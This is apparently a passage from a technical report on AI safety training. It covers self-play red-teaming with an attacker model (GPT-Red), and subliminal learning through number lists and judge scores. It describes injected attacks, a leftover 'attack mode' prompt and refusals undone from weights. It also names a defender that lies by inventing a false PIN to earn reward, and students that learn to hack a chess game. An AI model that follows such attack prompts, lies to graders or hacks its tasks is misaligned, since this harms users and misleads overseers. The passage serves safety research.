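If the attacker is an adapter, the developer can remove it and recover the original base model exactly, because training changes only the adapter and leaves the base model's weights frozen (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). In the method of La Malfa and colleagues, a developer can then release the base model with only the defender's adapter.

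Removing the adapter restores the attack ability the base model had before training, which may not be zero. Anyone with a copy of the adapter can easily reattach it. An adapter is much smaller than a full model and easier to copy, so the developer has to protect it as carefully as a complete attacker.

Retraining is the least certain option. A developer could train the attacker to refuse requests for attacks, but this mainly changes its willingness and may leave the skill intact. Anyone who holds the weights may also be able to undo the change, as researchers have done with Llama's refusals. In the experiments on repairing misaligned models, retrained models that behaved well in ordinary chat did not always behave well in other kinds of work. The developer would therefore need to test the retrained attacker with its old role prompt, with reworded versions of that prompt and in the kinds of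 job where it used to attack.

### Why a shared model has no separate attacker to delete

When one set of weights plays both attacker and defender, the developer can delete the attacker prompt from its own systems but can't delete what the model learned under that prompt. Even if the developer had recorded every update, it couldn't simply subtract the parts of each update that came from the attacker role. That would produce a model that never existed during training, because the defender's later updates were computed for weights that already included the attacker's earlier ones. The resulting model might resist attacks less well, or it might still be able to write them.

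The released defender may still attack when someone gives it the right prompt. Liu and colleagues mention users trying to activate the model's "attack mode". Their Qwen models almost never refused attack tasks during training, so the finished models would very probably follow the attack prompt used in training if a stranger entered it. Anyone with the training code can find that prompt.

Llama's refusals offer little protection either. Liu and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten Llama checkpoints developed the refusal behaviour they examined. Even at the average refusal rate of 25%, three out of four requests would succeed.

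The decision to release a model should depend on how much self-play improved its attacks. A tester could give the original and trained models the same role prompt, run both against defenders that neither was trained against, and count the successful attacks. If the trained model did no better than the original, releasing it would give attackers nothing new. If it did much better, the developer could finish by training it to refuse the role prompt, though this would have the same weaknesses as retraining a separate attacker.

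### What the production model learns from a separate attacker

GPT-Red's attacks reach the production model as input, in an email, a web page, a file or a user's message, and the model writes its own reply. Reinforcement learning scores that reply and changes its probability given the attack, π(y_D | y_A) in the earlier notation. It doesn't reward the model for producing the attack text, whereas imitation would make the model more likely to write what the attacker wrote.

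The production model still has to recognise attacks to resist them, and that knowledge might make it somewhat better at writing them if asked. A developer could measure this by comparing its attack-writing ability with that of a copy trained on the same tasks without the attacks.

The reward could also teach the defender bad habits, whatever the attacker's disposition. In one GPT-Red task, the defender must never reveal a PIN. If the grading program checks only for the real digits, a defender that invents a false PIN gets the same reward as one that refuses. Wallace and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but graders for such tasks should penalise lying as well as revealing the secret.

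### Could traits pass without visible signs?

A less obvious possibility is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. In a typical experiment, they told a model (the teacher) to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that was not a number. A second model (the student) trained on these lists then became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

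In their experiments, the preference passed only between models with the same base. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training move it a small distance d. The teacher's outputs on some input then change by about J·d, where J records how much each output changes when each weight does. If the student takes one small step from θ₀ to match those outputs, using squared error as the loss, its weights move by η·Jᵀ·J·d. The inner product of this movement with d is

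η · ‖J·d‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input is only a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the result no longer follows.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They trained many small students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal. The table gives the share of students that preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median increase among those students.

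| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible but usually much weaker.

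Harmful traits can be passed on in the same way as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game. Students that shared the teacher's base model and were trained on its number lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students trained on lists from ordinary or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3%. A model can therefore pick up a tendency to break rules from text that no content filter would catch.

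Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter, and mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt. In one case, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights.

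In all these experiments, the student learned to imitate the teacher's text or its probabilities. GPT-5.6 doesn't imitate GPT-Red, so GPT-Red appears unable to influence it in this way, even if the two models share a base model. Wallace and colleagues don't state whether they do.

### When the trait travels through the scores

A model trained on its own replies can still pick up a judge's trait through the scores it receives. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge that preferred one animal scored their output. The students never saw anything the judge wrote. Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, judge, task and animals, excluded two as invalid, and found statistically reliable transfer of the preference in 17.

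To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference in proportion to

Σ A(c) · k(c)

summed over the student's replies c. A(c) is the advantage that the judge's score gives a reply, and k(c) measures how far making that reply more likely also strengthens the preference. The trait passes when the judge happens to favour replies with a positive k(c).

The shifts were small. In an example Kim and Choi give, a transfer score of 0.035 means that training under one judge instead of its counterpart changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. In four of the successful combinations with Llama students, the sampled answers hardly changed. But when the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, these dispositions did appear in the students' answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

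In this kind of training, a trait would pass to the defender from the judge. The judge here is a set of programs and other models that decide whether the defender resisted the attack and finished the job. GPT-Red chooses the situations in which the defender practises, so it can influence which replies succeed, but it doesn't score them. A trait such as deceitfulness could pass this way only if the replies that best resist GPT-Red's attacks also made the defender more deceitful. The false PIN is an example of such a reply, but it would be a problem with any attacker.

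A developer could still accidentally create a stronger channel for passing the attacker's traits to other models. If the attacker grades the defender's replies, which might seem efficient because it knows a lot about attacks, its scores could carry its traits. So could example answers it writes for the production model to imitate, even if every answer looks harmless. Stored attacks also need care, because a later model pretrained on them would learn to predict them as text and not just to resist them. The most direct route would be to start a new product from the attacker's weights, which would carry over whatever disposition the attacker had.
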